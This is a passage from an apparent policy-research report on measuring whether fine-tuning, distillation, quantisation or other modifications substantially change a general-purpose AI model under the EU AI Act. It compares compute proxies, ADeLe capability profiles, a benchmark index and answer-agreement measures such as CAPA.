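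The narrow definition gives companies a reason to avoid changing the weights. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, expect some companies to steer a system with prompts instead of fine-tuning it, so they can argue that they have not substantially modified it, even where the effect is the same. Their paper is about high-risk systems, but a downstream modifier of a general-purpose model has the same incentive.

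A company can attach a small trained add-on, called an adapter, to a model whose own weights stay frozen. Sun and colleagues count the adapter as part of the model because it consists of trained parameters and adjusts the model's own parameters. By the same reasoning, a prompt made of trained numbers is part of the model, but a prompt written in words is not, even if both produce the same behaviour. Trained filters are less clear, and they include them only in some cases. Their rule about trained parts that cannot work separately suggests treating a filter that works on its own as a second model.

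If the law-office firm also fine-tunes the model to use its tools better, it changes both the model and the system. To separate the two effects, it would have to test the original and the modified model, each with and without the tools. The difference between the two models' results when both have the tools shows what the fine-tuning contributed to the finished product. If the firm compared only the original model without tools and the modified model with them, it would wrongly attribute the tools' effect to the fine-tuning.

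### Proxies other than compute

Once the modifier has established that it changed the model, it can record how much work went into the change. Pacchiardi and colleagues consider five kinds of proxy, but not all of them apply to every change.

| Alteration | Cost | Compute | Amount of data | Variety of data | Strength of the alteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | yes | yes | yes | yes | size of the update, number of parameters changed |
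| Distillation | yes | yes | yes | yes | the same, plus features of the teacher model |
| Unlearning | yes | yes | yes | yes | strength of unlearning |
| Pruning | yes | yes | depends on the method | depends on the method | strength of pruning |
| Quantisation | no | no | no | no | strength of quantisation |

In Pacchiardi and colleagues' table, strength is the only proxy that applies to quantisation, but in their text they describe compute as a proxy that applies to every alteration. The contradiction makes little practical difference. Quantisation rounds the weights, which takes some arithmetic but no training, so the compute figure would be close to zero whether the company kept half the digits or an eighth of them. A company that only rounds the weights will not meet the one-third criterion, even if the rounding ruins the model.

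Cost is easy to record, but Williams and colleagues object that it misses cheap modifications that increase risk, such as removing safeguards. Prices also differ between companies and fall over time, so the same change could cost very different amounts.

For ordinary fine-tuning, knowing the amount of data adds less information beyond compute than it seems to. If a modifier retrains all the weights and uses each token once, the ratio of its data to the original training data equals the ratio of its compute to the original compute. The two ratios differ when the modifier trains on the same data several times, or when the model generates many answers for each example it learns from.

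The variety of the training data could add information that compute doesn't capture. Training on a billion tokens of contracts takes the same compute as training on a billion tokens spread over law, chemistry, programming and forty languages, but the second set seems likelier to change the model broadly. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest measuring variety either by simple statistics on the words or by the level of different abilities the examples require. The content of the data also matters, and Williams and colleagues consider a criterion that would apply if the data included chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear material, though they warn that it may be impossible to separate such material from general biology.

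The strength of fine-tuning is hard to define by the share of parameters changed, because that share can differ widely between models that behave the same. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a popular way of training adapters, freezes each large table of weights and trains two thin tables, whose product is added to the large one. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, two thin tables of rank 8 contain 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% of the 16.8 million in the original. If the modifier then merges the product into the original table, nearly all of the 16.8 million weights change, but the model behaves the same. The modifier would therefore have to state whether it is counting the weights it trained or the weights that differ from the original.

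Even a well-defined count can mislead. Sun and colleagues note that light fine-tuning can shift behaviour considerably, for example by getting round safeguards, and may have more effect than extensive updates to the parameters. They also give the example of a company that replaces the activation function, the formula each unit of the network applies to its input, without changing any weights. This changes the architecture, and so the model, but uses no training data or training compute.

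### Adding and removing skills

The same amount of data or compute can also have very different effects depending on the modifier's aim. Pacchiardi and colleagues state that adding skills or knowledge to a model is much harder than removing them. They give no data for this, but a plausible explanation is that a skill depends on many weights working together, so a change that disturbs enough of them can destroy it. Coarse quantisation, for example, can make a model worse at mathematics in minutes, though it cannot teach the model a new language. To add a skill, training has to find a new combination of weights that works, usually from many examples, without damaging existing skills.

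The rule has exceptions. A modifier can add a skill with little compute if the model already has most of what the skill requires, which may be why DeepSeek's reinforcement learning achieved so much with so little. Removing something completely may also be harder than keeping it out of ordinary answers. And a removal can make a model more dangerous, because removing the tendency to refuse gives users access to abilities the model already had.

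Ten thousand training examples might be enough to remove a model's refusals but far too few to teach it a new language. A single threshold for the amount of data would treat both modifications alike. A modifier should record what the training was meant to add or remove, and a regulator would need separate thresholds for additions and removals. The stated aim is only a starting point, because training can have unintended effects.

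### Calibrating a proxy against measured change

A proxy is useful only if someone has shown how well it predicts the change in behaviour. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose a five-step protocol, to be repeated for each modification method, and use quantisation as their example. They describe an experimental design but report no results.

1. The researchers choose the quantities that describe the alteration. For quantisation, these are the number of bits per weight and the rounding scheme, which can be symmetric (the available values are centred on zero) or asymmetric (they are shifted to fit the actual weights).
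2. They plan experiments that vary these quantities systematically. The example uses 8, 6 and 4 bits, which allow 256, 64 and 16 different values per weight.
3. They apply the experiments to several models. The study suggests GPT-2, OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-7B, three older and fairly small language models.
4. They test every original and every altered model on the same set of tasks, called ADeLe, and calculate how far each model's abilities have moved.
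5. If the quantities predict this distance well enough, the researchers convert the threshold for a significant change in abilities into a threshold for the proxy.

Three bit widths and two rounding schemes give six altered versions of each model, so the full example needs 18 altered models and 3 originals. Suppose, using invented figures, that the line were again 1.0 and the models moved on average by 0.1 at 8 bits, 0.4 at 6 bits and 1.5 at 4 bits. A regulator could then let companies quantise to 6 bits without further tests and require tests at 4 bits.

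Averages are not enough for this, however. If one of the three models had changed by 1.1 at 6 bits, the rule would have failed for a third of the models tested. Pacchiardi and colleagues do not say how accurately a proxy must predict before a regulator may rely on it. Where predictions are uncertain, the proxy could still be used to pass clearly harmless modifications, and the modifier would test the rest directly.

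The choice of models is another weakness. GPT-2 dates from 2019, and a relationship found in three small, old models may not hold for a large reasoning model, which can carry an early rounding error through thousands of words of working. Researchers would have to include current models and repeat the experiment as new ones appear. They would also have to test combinations of modifications, because many companies fine-tune a model and then quantise it, and the combined effect may differ from the sum of the separate effects.

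Nobody could run the protocol for every possible modification. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest that regulators start with the few methods they believe account for most modified models: supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with LoRA, distillation, and quantisation. Each method needs its own calibration because the same sum of money buys a different amount of change. LoRA, for example, costs less than retraining all the weights. Companies can also work around a threshold once it is public. Williams and colleagues warn that a modifier could stop fine-tuning just below the limit or switch to a technique that the rule does not cover. A regulator would therefore need to repeat some of the direct tests, even for a proxy that once predicted well.

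Pacchiardi and colleagues set no threshold for any proxy, because the last step of the protocol converts a threshold for behaviour into one for the proxy, and they consider the behaviour threshold a legal and political choice. They call for experiments on the most common modifications and expect that, without strong proxies, finding out whether a model has changed significantly may be "moderately burdensome".

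## Measuring a change in capabilities

A tester can judge directly whether a modification changed a model's capabilities by giving the original and modified models the same tasks and comparing the results. The most obvious comparison, between average scores, depends on the mix of tasks as much as on the models. If most of the questions are easy, a large improvement on the hard ones barely changes the average. Researchers have proposed more informative comparisons based on levels of ability, an index that combines several benchmarks, and individual answers, but these methods can lead to opposite conclusions about the same modification.

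### Reading a level from the tasks a model fails

Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer to compare capability profiles. A profile lists a model's levels in several broad abilities, each estimated from the hardest tasks the model can usually solve. The method, called Annotated Demand Levels (ADeLe), comes from *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) and has four steps.

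1. The researchers define scales for what a task demands, from 0 (the task does not need this ability at all) to 5 or more. Of the 18 scales, 11 cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, 5 cover branches of knowledge, and 2 cover other sources of difficulty, namely how unusual the task is and how long it takes. A written rubric describes each level and gives three examples. For instance, a puzzle about what someone falsely believes may be level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.
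2. A language model, GPT-4o, applies the rubrics to every task. The collection has 16,108 individual tasks of 63 kinds from 20 benchmarks, which makes about 290,000 ratings. Five people also rated a sample, and GPT-4o's ratings correlated with their consensus at 0.86 on average.
3. The tester runs a model on all the tasks. For each ability and level, the tester keeps only the tasks on which no other demand is higher. Otherwise a model might fail a task rated for reasoning because it lacked the chemistry.
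4. The tester plots the success rate against the level of demand and fits a falling curve. The model's level is the point at which it succeeds half the time.

For knowledge of the natural sciences, step 3 left 3,785 tasks for Llama 3.1 405B. The model solved 62% of them, and the curve put it at level 4.3. Zhou and colleagues point out that repeating the level-5 tasks 500 times would push the score below 40% but leave the level at 4.3. A tester comparing two models therefore cannot change the difference between their levels just by changing the proportion of hard tasks.

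They tested whether the ratings could predict which tasks each of 15 models would solve. For each model they trained a random forest, a predictor that combines many simple decision trees, on the 18 demands and a number for how hard the answer is to guess. They report accuracy as the chance that the predictor ranks a task the model solved above one it failed, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The average was 0.84 on familiar kinds of task, 0.81 on new kinds and 0.75 on new benchmarks. A language model fine-tuned on the text of the questions did equally well on familiar kinds of task, but fell to 0.79 on new kinds. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), a paper on measuring propensities, also uses ADeLe's ratings as inputs for predictors.

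These results support the ratings more than the profiles, because the predictor learns from a task's demands and the model's past successes and failures and does not need the model's estimated levels. The experiments also do not show how modifying a model affects its profile. The 15 models include four Qwen models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers, but not the Qwen models it started from.

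### Four domains and two distances

Pacchiardi and colleagues do not use all 18 scales. They use the four domains that Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, chose for deciding whether a model is general-purpose at all:

- attention and search: focusing on the relevant information and finding items that meet given criteria;
- comprehension and compositional expression: understanding language and expressing ideas in it;
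- conceptualisation, learning and abstraction: generalising from examples and learning from instructions;
- quantitative and logical reasoning: working with numbers and drawing conclusions from rules and premises.

Burden and colleagues selected these abilities from a list of 14 and accept that a different selection may be defensible. A company could use the same test results to determine whether its model is general-purpose and how much a modification has changed its capabilities.

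The tester can use the four levels for each model to calculate a distance between the models. Pacchiardi and colleagues consider the sum of the absolute differences (the L1 or Manhattan distance) and the largest absolute difference (the L∞ or Chebyshev distance). The table shows both distances for four invented modifications. The last column shows the sum of the differences with their signs kept.

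| Changes in the four domains | Sum of absolute differences | Largest difference | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.4, +0.4, +0.4, +0.4 | 1.6 | 0.4 | +1.6 |
| +0.1, +0.1, +0.2, +1.2 | 1.6 | 1.2 | +1.6 |
| −0.4, −0.4, −0.4, −0.4 | 1.6 | 0.4 | −1.6 |
| +0.8, −0.8, 0, 0 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0 |

For scale, Burden and colleagues report average levels over the four domains of 2.30 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 3.90 for GPT-4o and 5.33 for OpenAI's o1. A rise of 0.4 in every domain is slightly less than the gap between two Qwen models that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers, which average 3.68 (7 billion parameters) and 4.13 (14 billion parameters).

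Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer the sum because it includes every domain and adds up over a chain of modifications, as long as no step reverses an earlier one. The largest difference does not add up like this. Suppose one company raises a model's reasoning by 0.4 and the next raises its comprehension by 0.4. The largest difference is 0.4 for each step and also for the total change, although the final model has improved in two domains. The sum is 0.4 for each step and 0.8 for the total change.

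This is a good reason to use the sum for tracking a chain of modifications, but a weaker reason to use it alone for deciding whether one change is significant. In the second row of the table, the model can handle reasoning tasks more than a full level harder than before, which may matter more to a regulator than the slight improvement everywhere in the first row. If the threshold for the sum were 2.0, neither modification would count as significant. A second threshold for the largest difference, say at 1.0, would catch the large rise in reasoning. Both distances are calculated from the same four numbers, so using both requires no extra measurements.

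Adding the differences also assumes that a step of 0.4 is equally large in every domain. The rubrics are meant to ensure this, but it is hard to verify that level 4 in comprehension is as demanding as level 4 in reasoning. Burden and colleagues suggest basing the levels on the share of people who can solve a task, so that one person in ten could solve a level-1 task, one in a hundred a level-2 task, and so on. In any domain, a rise of 0.4 would then mean that the model could solve tasks that only about 40% as many people can solve. They concede that confirming level 5 directly would take about 100,000 participants, and propose extrapolating from easier tasks or recruiting experts.

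The sum also counts some improvements twice. In the ADeLe collection, tasks that demand much abstraction usually demand much logical reasoning too, so training that improves one will probably raise the measured level of both. The sum also depends on how the tester divides the domains. Comprehension and reasoning each have two subdomains, and a tester who counts these separately adds six terms instead of four and can get a larger sum for the same modification.

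Both distances ignore direction. A modifier that worsens the original model in all four domains gets the same result as one that improves it by the same amounts, and so does one that improves reasoning at the expense of comprehension. This is defensible for the legal test, because the European Commission asks only whether the change is significant. But people want a modifier to be treated as a new provider for different reasons. Someone building on a damaged model needs to know what no longer works, while a regulator worried about dangerous capabilities mainly needs to know what has improved. A modifier should therefore report the signed change in each domain alongside the distance.

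### What the four domains miss

None of the four domains measures knowledge. The firm that fine-tunes a model on contracts and court decisions might teach it a great deal of law without improving its reasoning, and the model's levels in the four domains might then hardly change. ADeLe's scale for knowledge of the applied sciences, which include law, would detect the change, but Pacchiardi and colleagues leave that scale out. They expect the shorter list to make the method easier to apply "at the cost of a minor decrease in sensitivity", but the decrease would be more than minor for fine-tuning on specialist material or for unlearning.

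Across the 15 models, Zhou and colleagues found that knowledge depends mostly on a model's size, while reasoning training improves logical and quantitative reasoning, the ability to identify relevant information and, to their surprise, social understanding. Small models trained on the answers of larger ones lose knowledge but can keep much of the gain in reasoning. For example, DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter Qwen model averages 4.40 over the four domains, half a level above GPT-4o. A company that compared a large model with a small distilled copy on only these domains could miss much of what the copy had lost.

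The remedy is to include the five knowledge scales, at least when the modification concerns knowledge. However, every scale has some measurement error, and these errors accumulate in a sum of absolute differences. A regulator could limit this by keeping a separate sum for knowledge.

A change in reliability is harder to see. Suppose the original model solves 90% of level-3 tasks, 50% of level-4 tasks and 10% of level-5 tasks, and the modified model solves 70%, 50% and 30%. Both are at level 4, because both succeed half the time there. But the modified model fails three times as many level-3 tasks, and a company that relied on it for those would notice at once. The tester has already drawn the curve, so it should report the slope as well as the point where the curve crosses 50%.

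A profile also gives little information about narrow changes. Pacchiardi and colleagues accept this because they want a model to count as new if it has changed across a large set of tasks, but not if it has only improved at a few specific ones. This approach fits the definition of a general-purpose model, which refers to a wide range of tasks, but is less suited to systemic risk, because one narrow skill can be dangerous. They also note that a model's propensities may change while its capabilities stay the same, and leave a profile that combines the two to future work.

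The collection contains only text, few tasks that require a model to act over several steps, and only about 300 usable tasks for social understanding. It also has too few very hard tasks for the strongest models. Zhou and colleagues found that the best models still succeeded well above zero per cent of the time at level 5. The scale has no upper limit, so the method can still give such a model a level above 5, as it did for o1, but only by extending the fitted curve beyond most of the data. To keep the curve from levelling off, the researchers force it towards zero at level 20 and give that artificial point half of the total weight. If a modification raises a model's level from 5.2 to 5.8, part of the difference may come from this assumption.

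### One index from several benchmarks

A regulator that wants a single number can combine existing benchmark scores. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, another study for the Joint Research Centre, do this to decide which models belong among the most advanced. They ran 33 models on four benchmarks:

- MMLU-Pro, questions from many subjects with ten options each;
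- GPQA-diamond, science questions that can take an expert more than half an hour;
- MATH-level-5, the hardest level of a set of mathematics problems;
- HumanEval, a set of programming tasks.

The capability index is derived by putting models' scores on four benchmarks on a common scale and applying principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores along which the models differ most. This combination is interpreted as general capability. To calculate the index, a tester writes each score as a fraction between 0 and 1, multiplies it by its weight (3.27 for GPQA-diamond, 2.60 for MMLU-Pro, 2.30 for MATH-level-5 and 1.98 for HumanEval), adds the four products and subtracts 5.25.

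The threshold is the index of a reference model, and any model at or above it would have high-impact capabilities. Hobbhahn and colleagues use GPT-4o as an example, which scored 0.735, 0.439, 0.476 and 0.902. The formula gives it an index of 0.98, or 0.99 with unrounded weights. They stress that the choice of reference model is up to the authority, and that o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 would have been more realistic by July 2025.

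This threshold marks a level of capability rather than a change in it. Mistral Large, at 0.94, would need to gain only 0.05 to reach it, while a model already above it could improve greatly without crossing it. To judge a modification, a tester would have to compare the index values of the original and modified models. If a company raised GPT-4o's mathematics score by 20 percentage points and changed nothing else, the index would rise by 0.46. That would put the modified model between Gemini 1.5 Flash, at 1.34, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 1.78.

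Unlike the distance between two profiles, the difference in the index shows whether a model has improved or got worse, but gains and losses can cancel out. A modification that raises GPQA-diamond by 10 points and lowers MATH-level-5 by 14 barely changes the index. The index captures 69% of the variation among the 33 models. Two further combinations of benchmark scores account for another 18% and 6%, and a modification that mainly affects these would change the index little.

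Hobbhahn and colleagues tested how stable their ranking of 33 very different models is. When they removed one benchmark, about 4% of all pairs of models changed places. This is reassuring for ranking such varied models, but less so for comparing a modified model with its original, because pairs with similar scores are the most likely to change places and many modified models will score close to their originals.

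Hobbhahn and colleagues' table lists DeepSeek's V3 at 1.83 and R1, which DeepSeek built from V3's base model, at −2.66. That drop is nearly two thirds of the gap between the best and the worst of the 33 models, yet R1 was a large improvement on V3. They explain that R1 kept running out of tokens before it submitted an answer, and they present the table only as a proof of concept. But a tester who compared the two models from these figures alone would have reported a collapse in capabilities, and would have had to read some of the answers to notice the mistake.

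### When a model has almost solved the benchmarks

The index cannot exceed 4.90 (2.60 + 3.27 + 2.30 + 1.98 − 5.25), the score of a model that answers every question correctly. In February 2025, the best model in the table, OpenAI's o3-mini, scored 3.11, with 95% on MATH-level-5 and 97% on HumanEval. If a company modified o3-mini to get perfect scores on both benchmarks, its index would rise by only 0.17, however much better it had become at mathematics and programming. That increase is smaller than the gap between GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o.

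As models get better, the rest of the index also saturates. Suppose an original model in 2026 scores 95% on all four benchmarks, which puts it at 4.39. No modification could raise the index by more than 0.51, and the practical limit would be lower because some questions have wrong answers in the key. An index based on nearly solved benchmarks can therefore miss improvements, though it would still show losses in full because the model's scores have plenty of room to fall.

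Hobbhahn and colleagues propose replacing saturated benchmarks every six months. They count a benchmark as saturated when the three best models score within one percentage point of the maximum. A benchmark on which the best models score 97% could therefore stay in use, though it has little room left to show an improvement. They also suspected in 2025 that HumanEval might already be saturated.

Adding benchmarks to an index changes how much each benchmark counts, so an index value from January cannot be subtracted from one from July to measure a change in capabilities. The tester has to run both models on the same set of benchmarks, which is impossible if the provider has withdrawn the original model and the modifier never had a copy of its weights.

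The Epoch Capabilities Index, published by the research organisation Epoch AI, jointly estimates the difficulty of many benchmarks and the capability of many models, and places them on one scale. Two models can then be compared even if they were tested on partly different benchmarks, and harder benchmarks can extend the scale upwards when models solve the old ones. The index is therefore more useful than a fixed set of four benchmarks for following progress over several years.

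The index still gives only one number, which is a drawback for judging a modification because a gain in one ability can hide a loss in another. Zhou and colleagues also object to methods of this type in general, because the scale depends on the whole population of models and benchmarks, and results can shift whenever someone adds new ones. An update could make a company's modification look slightly larger or smaller although neither model had changed, so the company would need to calculate both models' values from the same edition of the index. An ADeLe level does not depend on which other models a tester includes, although it does depend on keeping the same ratings.

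### Comparing the answers themselves

A tester can measure how often two models give the same answers, rather than how well each performs. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces such a measure for multiple-choice questions, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA). It needs only the models' outputs, so it also works for models available only through an API.

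Two good models agree often simply because both are right. If two unrelated models each answer 90% of the questions correctly, both will be right on about 81% of them by chance. CAPA therefore subtracts the agreement that two unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

To calculate the observed agreement, the tester multiplies the probabilities that the two models assign to each option, adds up the products for each question and averages the sums over all questions. This average is the chance that the two models would pick the same option if each chose at random according to its own probabilities. To calculate the expected agreement, the tester needs only the average probability each model gives to the correct option. Suppose these averages are 0.70 for the original model and 0.75 for the modified one, and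 each question has four options. The chance that both pick the correct option is 0.70 × 0.75 = 0.525. The chance that both pick the same wrong option is 0.30 × 0.25 / 3 = 0.025, because the formula spreads the remaining probability evenly over the three wrong options. The expected agreement is the sum of these chances, 0.55. If the observed agreement is 0.70, CAPA is (0.70 − 0.55) / (1 − 0.55) ≈ 0.33.

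A CAPA of 0 means the models agree no more than unrelated ones would, 1 means they agree perfectly, and a negative value means they disagree more than chance would explain. So 0.33 is a third of the agreement that was possible beyond chance. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest treating a modified model as distinct if its CAPA with the original falls below a fixed limit.

But an unchanged model can have a CAPA below 1 when compared with itself. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.7 and each of the three others 0.1 on every question. Its observed agreement is 0.7² + 3 × 0.1² = 0.52. Its expected agreement is 0.49 + 0.03, which is also 0.52, so its CAPA is 0. A fixed limit would therefore classify the unchanged model as distinct. Real models are usually more confident on some questions than on others, which raises their CAPA, but only a model that is always completely certain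 reaches 1.

The tester therefore has to calculate the original model's CAPA with itself first. A value of 0.33 for the modified model indicates little change if the original's value is 0.35, but a great deal if it is 0.90. The tester can also ignore the probabilities and count only the option each model chose. An unchanged model then scores 1 as long as it always chooses the same option for a given question. This version loses information about how confident the models are, but the tester needs it when an API does not provide the probabilities.

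Where the probabilities are available, Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend recording them for the option labels, such as A or B, rather than for the full answers, which may consist of several tokens. The tester then divides each label's probability by the sum for all the labels, because a model also gives some probability to words that are not options.

CAPA also distinguishes between different mistakes. An older measure called error consistency counts two wrong answers as agreement, even if the original model answers B and the modified model answers C. The difference can matter for a modification, because a model that used to overestimate a contract's notice period and now underestimates it has changed even if its score is the same.

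### Same profile, different answers

Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that a profile and a comparison of answers measure largely independent things. Suppose a benchmark has 100 four-option questions at level 4. The original model answers only the first 50 correctly, and the modified model only the other 50. Both succeed half the time, so both are at level 4 and the distance between their profiles is zero. But they never choose the same option. The expected agreement is 0.25 + 0.25 / 3 ≈ 0.33, so CAPA, calculated from the chosen options, is −0.5.

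Conversely, a modification can change few answers but greatly improve performance on the hardest questions. Suppose both models give identical answers to 900 questions up to level 4, of which 810 are correct. Of another 100 questions at level 5, the original model answers 20 correctly, and the modified model answers the same 20 and 60 more. If the models also give the same wrong answers to the 20 questions they both miss, they agree on 94% of all questions, and CAPA is about 0.76. But the success rate at level 5 has risen from 20% to 80%, which moves the model from below that level to above it. A tester who looked only at the share of changed answers could easily take this for a minor modification.

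Real modifications can resemble either case. Coarse rounding of the weights might change many answers at random, with new mistakes and new successes roughly balancing. Training on difficult mathematics might leave most answers unchanged but alter those to the hardest questions. The second kind of change matters more for judging whether a model's capabilities have changed, which supports Pacchiardi and colleagues' preference for profiles. The first kind still matters to a company whose product depended on particular answers.

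Using both methods takes little extra work. A tester who has run a large set of tasks on two models to build their profiles already has the individual answers, and can use them to calculate CAPA for the multiple-choice tasks. If the profile is stable but many answers have changed, the tester can check which subjects the changed answers come from. This might reveal a narrow change that was hidden by averaging over four broad domains.

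CAPA depends heavily on the choice of benchmark, so a modifier could pick questions that its training did not affect. CAPA also becomes unstable when both models answer nearly everything correctly. If each model is right on 98% of four-option questions, the expected agreement is about 0.96. CAPA is then 0.75 if the models give different answers to 1% of the questions, and 0.49 if they differ on 2%. On such a benchmark, the share of changed answers is easier to interpret.

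People mostly use these models to write free text, and CAPA does not cover that. Goel and colleagues used only multiple-choice questions because they consider methods for scoring free text too immature. They suggest a version for tasks with one exact answer. This version assumes that two models never make the same mistake by chance, and according to Pacchiardi and colleagues it remains untested.

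The evidence for CAPA comes from two experiments, neither of which tested whether it tracks the size of a modification. Goel and colleagues had nine language models mark other models' answers and found that they gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after allowing for accuracy. They also found that a model learns more from another model's answers when the two make different mistakes. Pacchiardi and colleagues reasonably take these findings as a sign that CAPA captures something real about behaviour.

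In a further experiment with 130 models, Goel and colleagues compared only models from different developers, to exclude similarities due to distillation or continued training. They found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. So a high CAPA does not prove that one model is a lightly modified copy of another, and a limit that a regulator chooses for today's models may be too low for later ones.

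### Checking whether a served model has changed

If a provider updates a model behind an API between the modifier's baseline and final tests, the modifier may attribute the resulting change to its own training. A regulator has a similar problem when checking whether the model on sale is still the one the company tested. Goel and colleagues mention earlier research on finding the side effects of API updates.

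Most services choose among possible answers at random, so an unchanged model can give two different replies to the same question. Because sending a question twice is not enough to detect a change, a statistical test has to compare the whole distribution of answers. A permutation test is one simple way to do this.

1. The tester sends 100 fixed prompts to the service in March, ten times each, and does the same in June with identical settings.
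2. For each prompt, the tester calculates how often two answers from different months differ, and how often two answers from the same month differ. Suppose the averages are 42% and 35%, a gap of 7 points.
3. The tester mixes the 20 answers to each prompt, divides them at random into two groups of ten and calculates the gap again. After 1,000 repetitions, this shows how large a gap chance alone produces.
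4. If only 3 of the 1,000 random divisions produce a gap of 7 points or more, chance is an unlikely explanation, and the service has probably changed.

The figures are invented. The procedure requires neither the model's weights nor the correct answers, and it works on free text if the tester has a rule for deciding when two answers differ. It can therefore detect changes that a multiple-choice benchmark would miss.

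A test for differences in a model's answers does not show how important a change is. With enough prompts, it will detect even a difference in punctuation. Nor does it show the cause, since a new filter, a new system prompt or coarser rounding of the weights can all alter the answers. If the test finds nothing, the model may still have changed on subjects that the prompts did not cover. A modifier can use the test to confirm that its baseline is still valid. If the test finds a difference, the modifier has to measure the original model's capabilities again before it can determine the effect of its own training.

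## Measuring a change in generality and range of use

The Commission's test lists generality separately from capabilities, but the Act does not define generality. It can mean how many abilities a model has at a given level, how evenly the model performs, or how varied its uses are. One modification can increase one of these and reduce another. If the law-office firm trains a model so heavily on contracts that the model gets worse at mathematics, it has fewer strong abilities, but customers may find uses for it that nobody had for the original.

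### Counting strong abilities

Burden and colleagues propose a procedure for deciding whether a model is general-purpose from its levels in the four domains. The tester first rules out any model that cannot take instructions through text, speech or examples. The tester then measures each domain with the type of input and output that suits the model best, so poor spoken reasoning does not count against a model that reasons well in text. Finally, the tester either averages the four levels and compares the result with a threshold, or applies a threshold to each domain and counts the passes. They give two passes as an example of a sufficient number, and later suggest three out of four.

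Suppose the threshold is 4.0 and a company trains a model for quantitative work. The model's reasoning improves by a full level, but its scores in two other domains drop below 4.0.

| | Original model | Modified model |
|---|---|---|
| Attention and search | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Comprehension and expression | 4.2 | 3.5 |
| Conceptualisation, learning and abstraction | 4.1 | 3.4 |
| Quantitative and logical reasoning | 4.2 | 5.2 |
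| Domains at 4.0 or above | 4 | 2 |
| Arithmetic mean | 4.15 | 4.05 |
| Geometric mean | 4.15 | 3.99 |
| Harmonic mean | 4.15 | 3.94 |

The geometric mean (the fourth root of the product) and the harmonic mean (four divided by the sum of the reciprocals) penalise weak domains more than the arithmetic mean does. The modified model still counts as general-purpose under the arithmetic mean or a rule that requires two passes, but not under the geometric mean, the harmonic mean or a rule that requires three passes.

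Burden and colleagues found that the choice of mean made little difference for the 15 models they examined, and they consider the arithmetic mean reasonable because it is the simplest. But most of those models had fairly even profiles, and specialised training tends to make a profile uneven. In the example, the arithmetic mean falls by only 0.1 although three domains have moved by 0.7 or more. The pass count is more useful for judging a modification because it shows which abilities fell below the line.

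The position of the line matters even more. Burden and colleagues leave the choice to the authorities but think 4.0 fits regulatory expectations. They name GPT-4o as a model that this line would rightly include, but GPT-4o averages 3.90, which is below it. Recital 98 of the Act suggests a much lower line. It treats models with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data as general, and Llama 3.2 1B, which is about that size, averages 1.61.

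If the line were at 1.6, both models in the example would pass in all four domains, and the count would show no change. The line for deciding whether a model is general-purpose is therefore poorly suited to measuring how much its generality has changed. A tester could instead count the passes at several levels. In the example, the count stays at four at level 3, falls from four to two at level 4, and rises from zero to one at level 5.

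A count over four domains also cannot show a gain in generality if the model already passes in all four. Burden and colleagues' longer list of abilities, which includes visual processing, auditory processing and planning, would leave room for gains. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a review, compares two coarser ways of grading generality. Morris and colleagues distinguish only narrow from general systems, so a general model that becomes broader stays in the same class. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use five levels based on the range of tasks an agent masters. The fourth covers most domains of human cognitive work and the fifth covers all of them. Even on that scale, a modification would have to be very large to move a model up a level.

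### Narrow models trained with much compute

The European Commission gives several examples of models that used 10^24 FLOP, ten times its compute threshold for a general-purpose model, but can do only a narrow set of tasks. Some of them meet its indicative criterion, which combines compute with the type of output, and still fall outside the definition:

- transcribing speech;
- reading text aloud;
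- raising the resolution of images;
- filling in missing parts of images;
- generating music from prompts and lyrics.

Models that play chess or predict the weather do not even meet the criterion, because they do not produce language, or images or video from text. The Commission also describes a sound-effects model that can produce speech but cannot keep it consistent over a brief conversation. This example implies that modifying a model to produce a new type of output adds little to its generality if the model cannot do much with that output.

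Suppose a company takes a language model that was trained with 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP and spends another 10^24 FLOP training it on speech transcription, until it can do nothing else. The modification used about 42% of the original compute, so it meets the one-third criterion, and the loss of generality is large. Yet the Commission uses such a transcription model as an example of a model that is not general-purpose. Since section 3.2 is about who becomes the provider of a general-purpose model, the most natural reading is that the company has no duties under Chapter V for the modified model.

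A company that narrows a model considerably might become a provider, but oddly, one that narrows it so much that it is no longer general-purpose would not. Pacchiardi and colleagues note that a modification can end a model's general-purpose status, but they leave the question aside. A tester should therefore check whether the modified model is still general-purpose before measuring how much its generality has changed.

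The four domains do not suit every model that the Commission might consider general-purpose. It accepts that text-to-image and text-to-video models may qualify, because people can use them to make many kinds of content. Such a model would struggle to show quantitative reasoning in a picture and might fail Burden and colleagues' test both before and after a modification. A tester would need separate tasks for it, such as making diagrams, editing photographs and designing packaging.

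### Measuring evenness

A model can also lose generality by becoming erratic, solving hard tasks of one kind but failing easy tasks of another. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021) propose a measure for this in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*. They call a system fully general if it solves every task up to some level of difficulty, however low.

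The tester sorts tasks by difficulty h and records the share ψ(h) that the model solves at each difficulty. Four quantities follow:

- capability, Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh, the area under the curve;
- the moment, M = ∫ h · ψ(h) dh, which gives more weight to success on hard tasks;
- spread, S = √(2M − Ψ²);
- generality, Γ = 1/S.

If a model solves everything up to difficulty 4 and nothing above, Ψ is 4 and M is 8. The spread is then √(16 − 16) = 0, and generality is infinite. The spread increases if the model fails easier tasks while solving harder ones.

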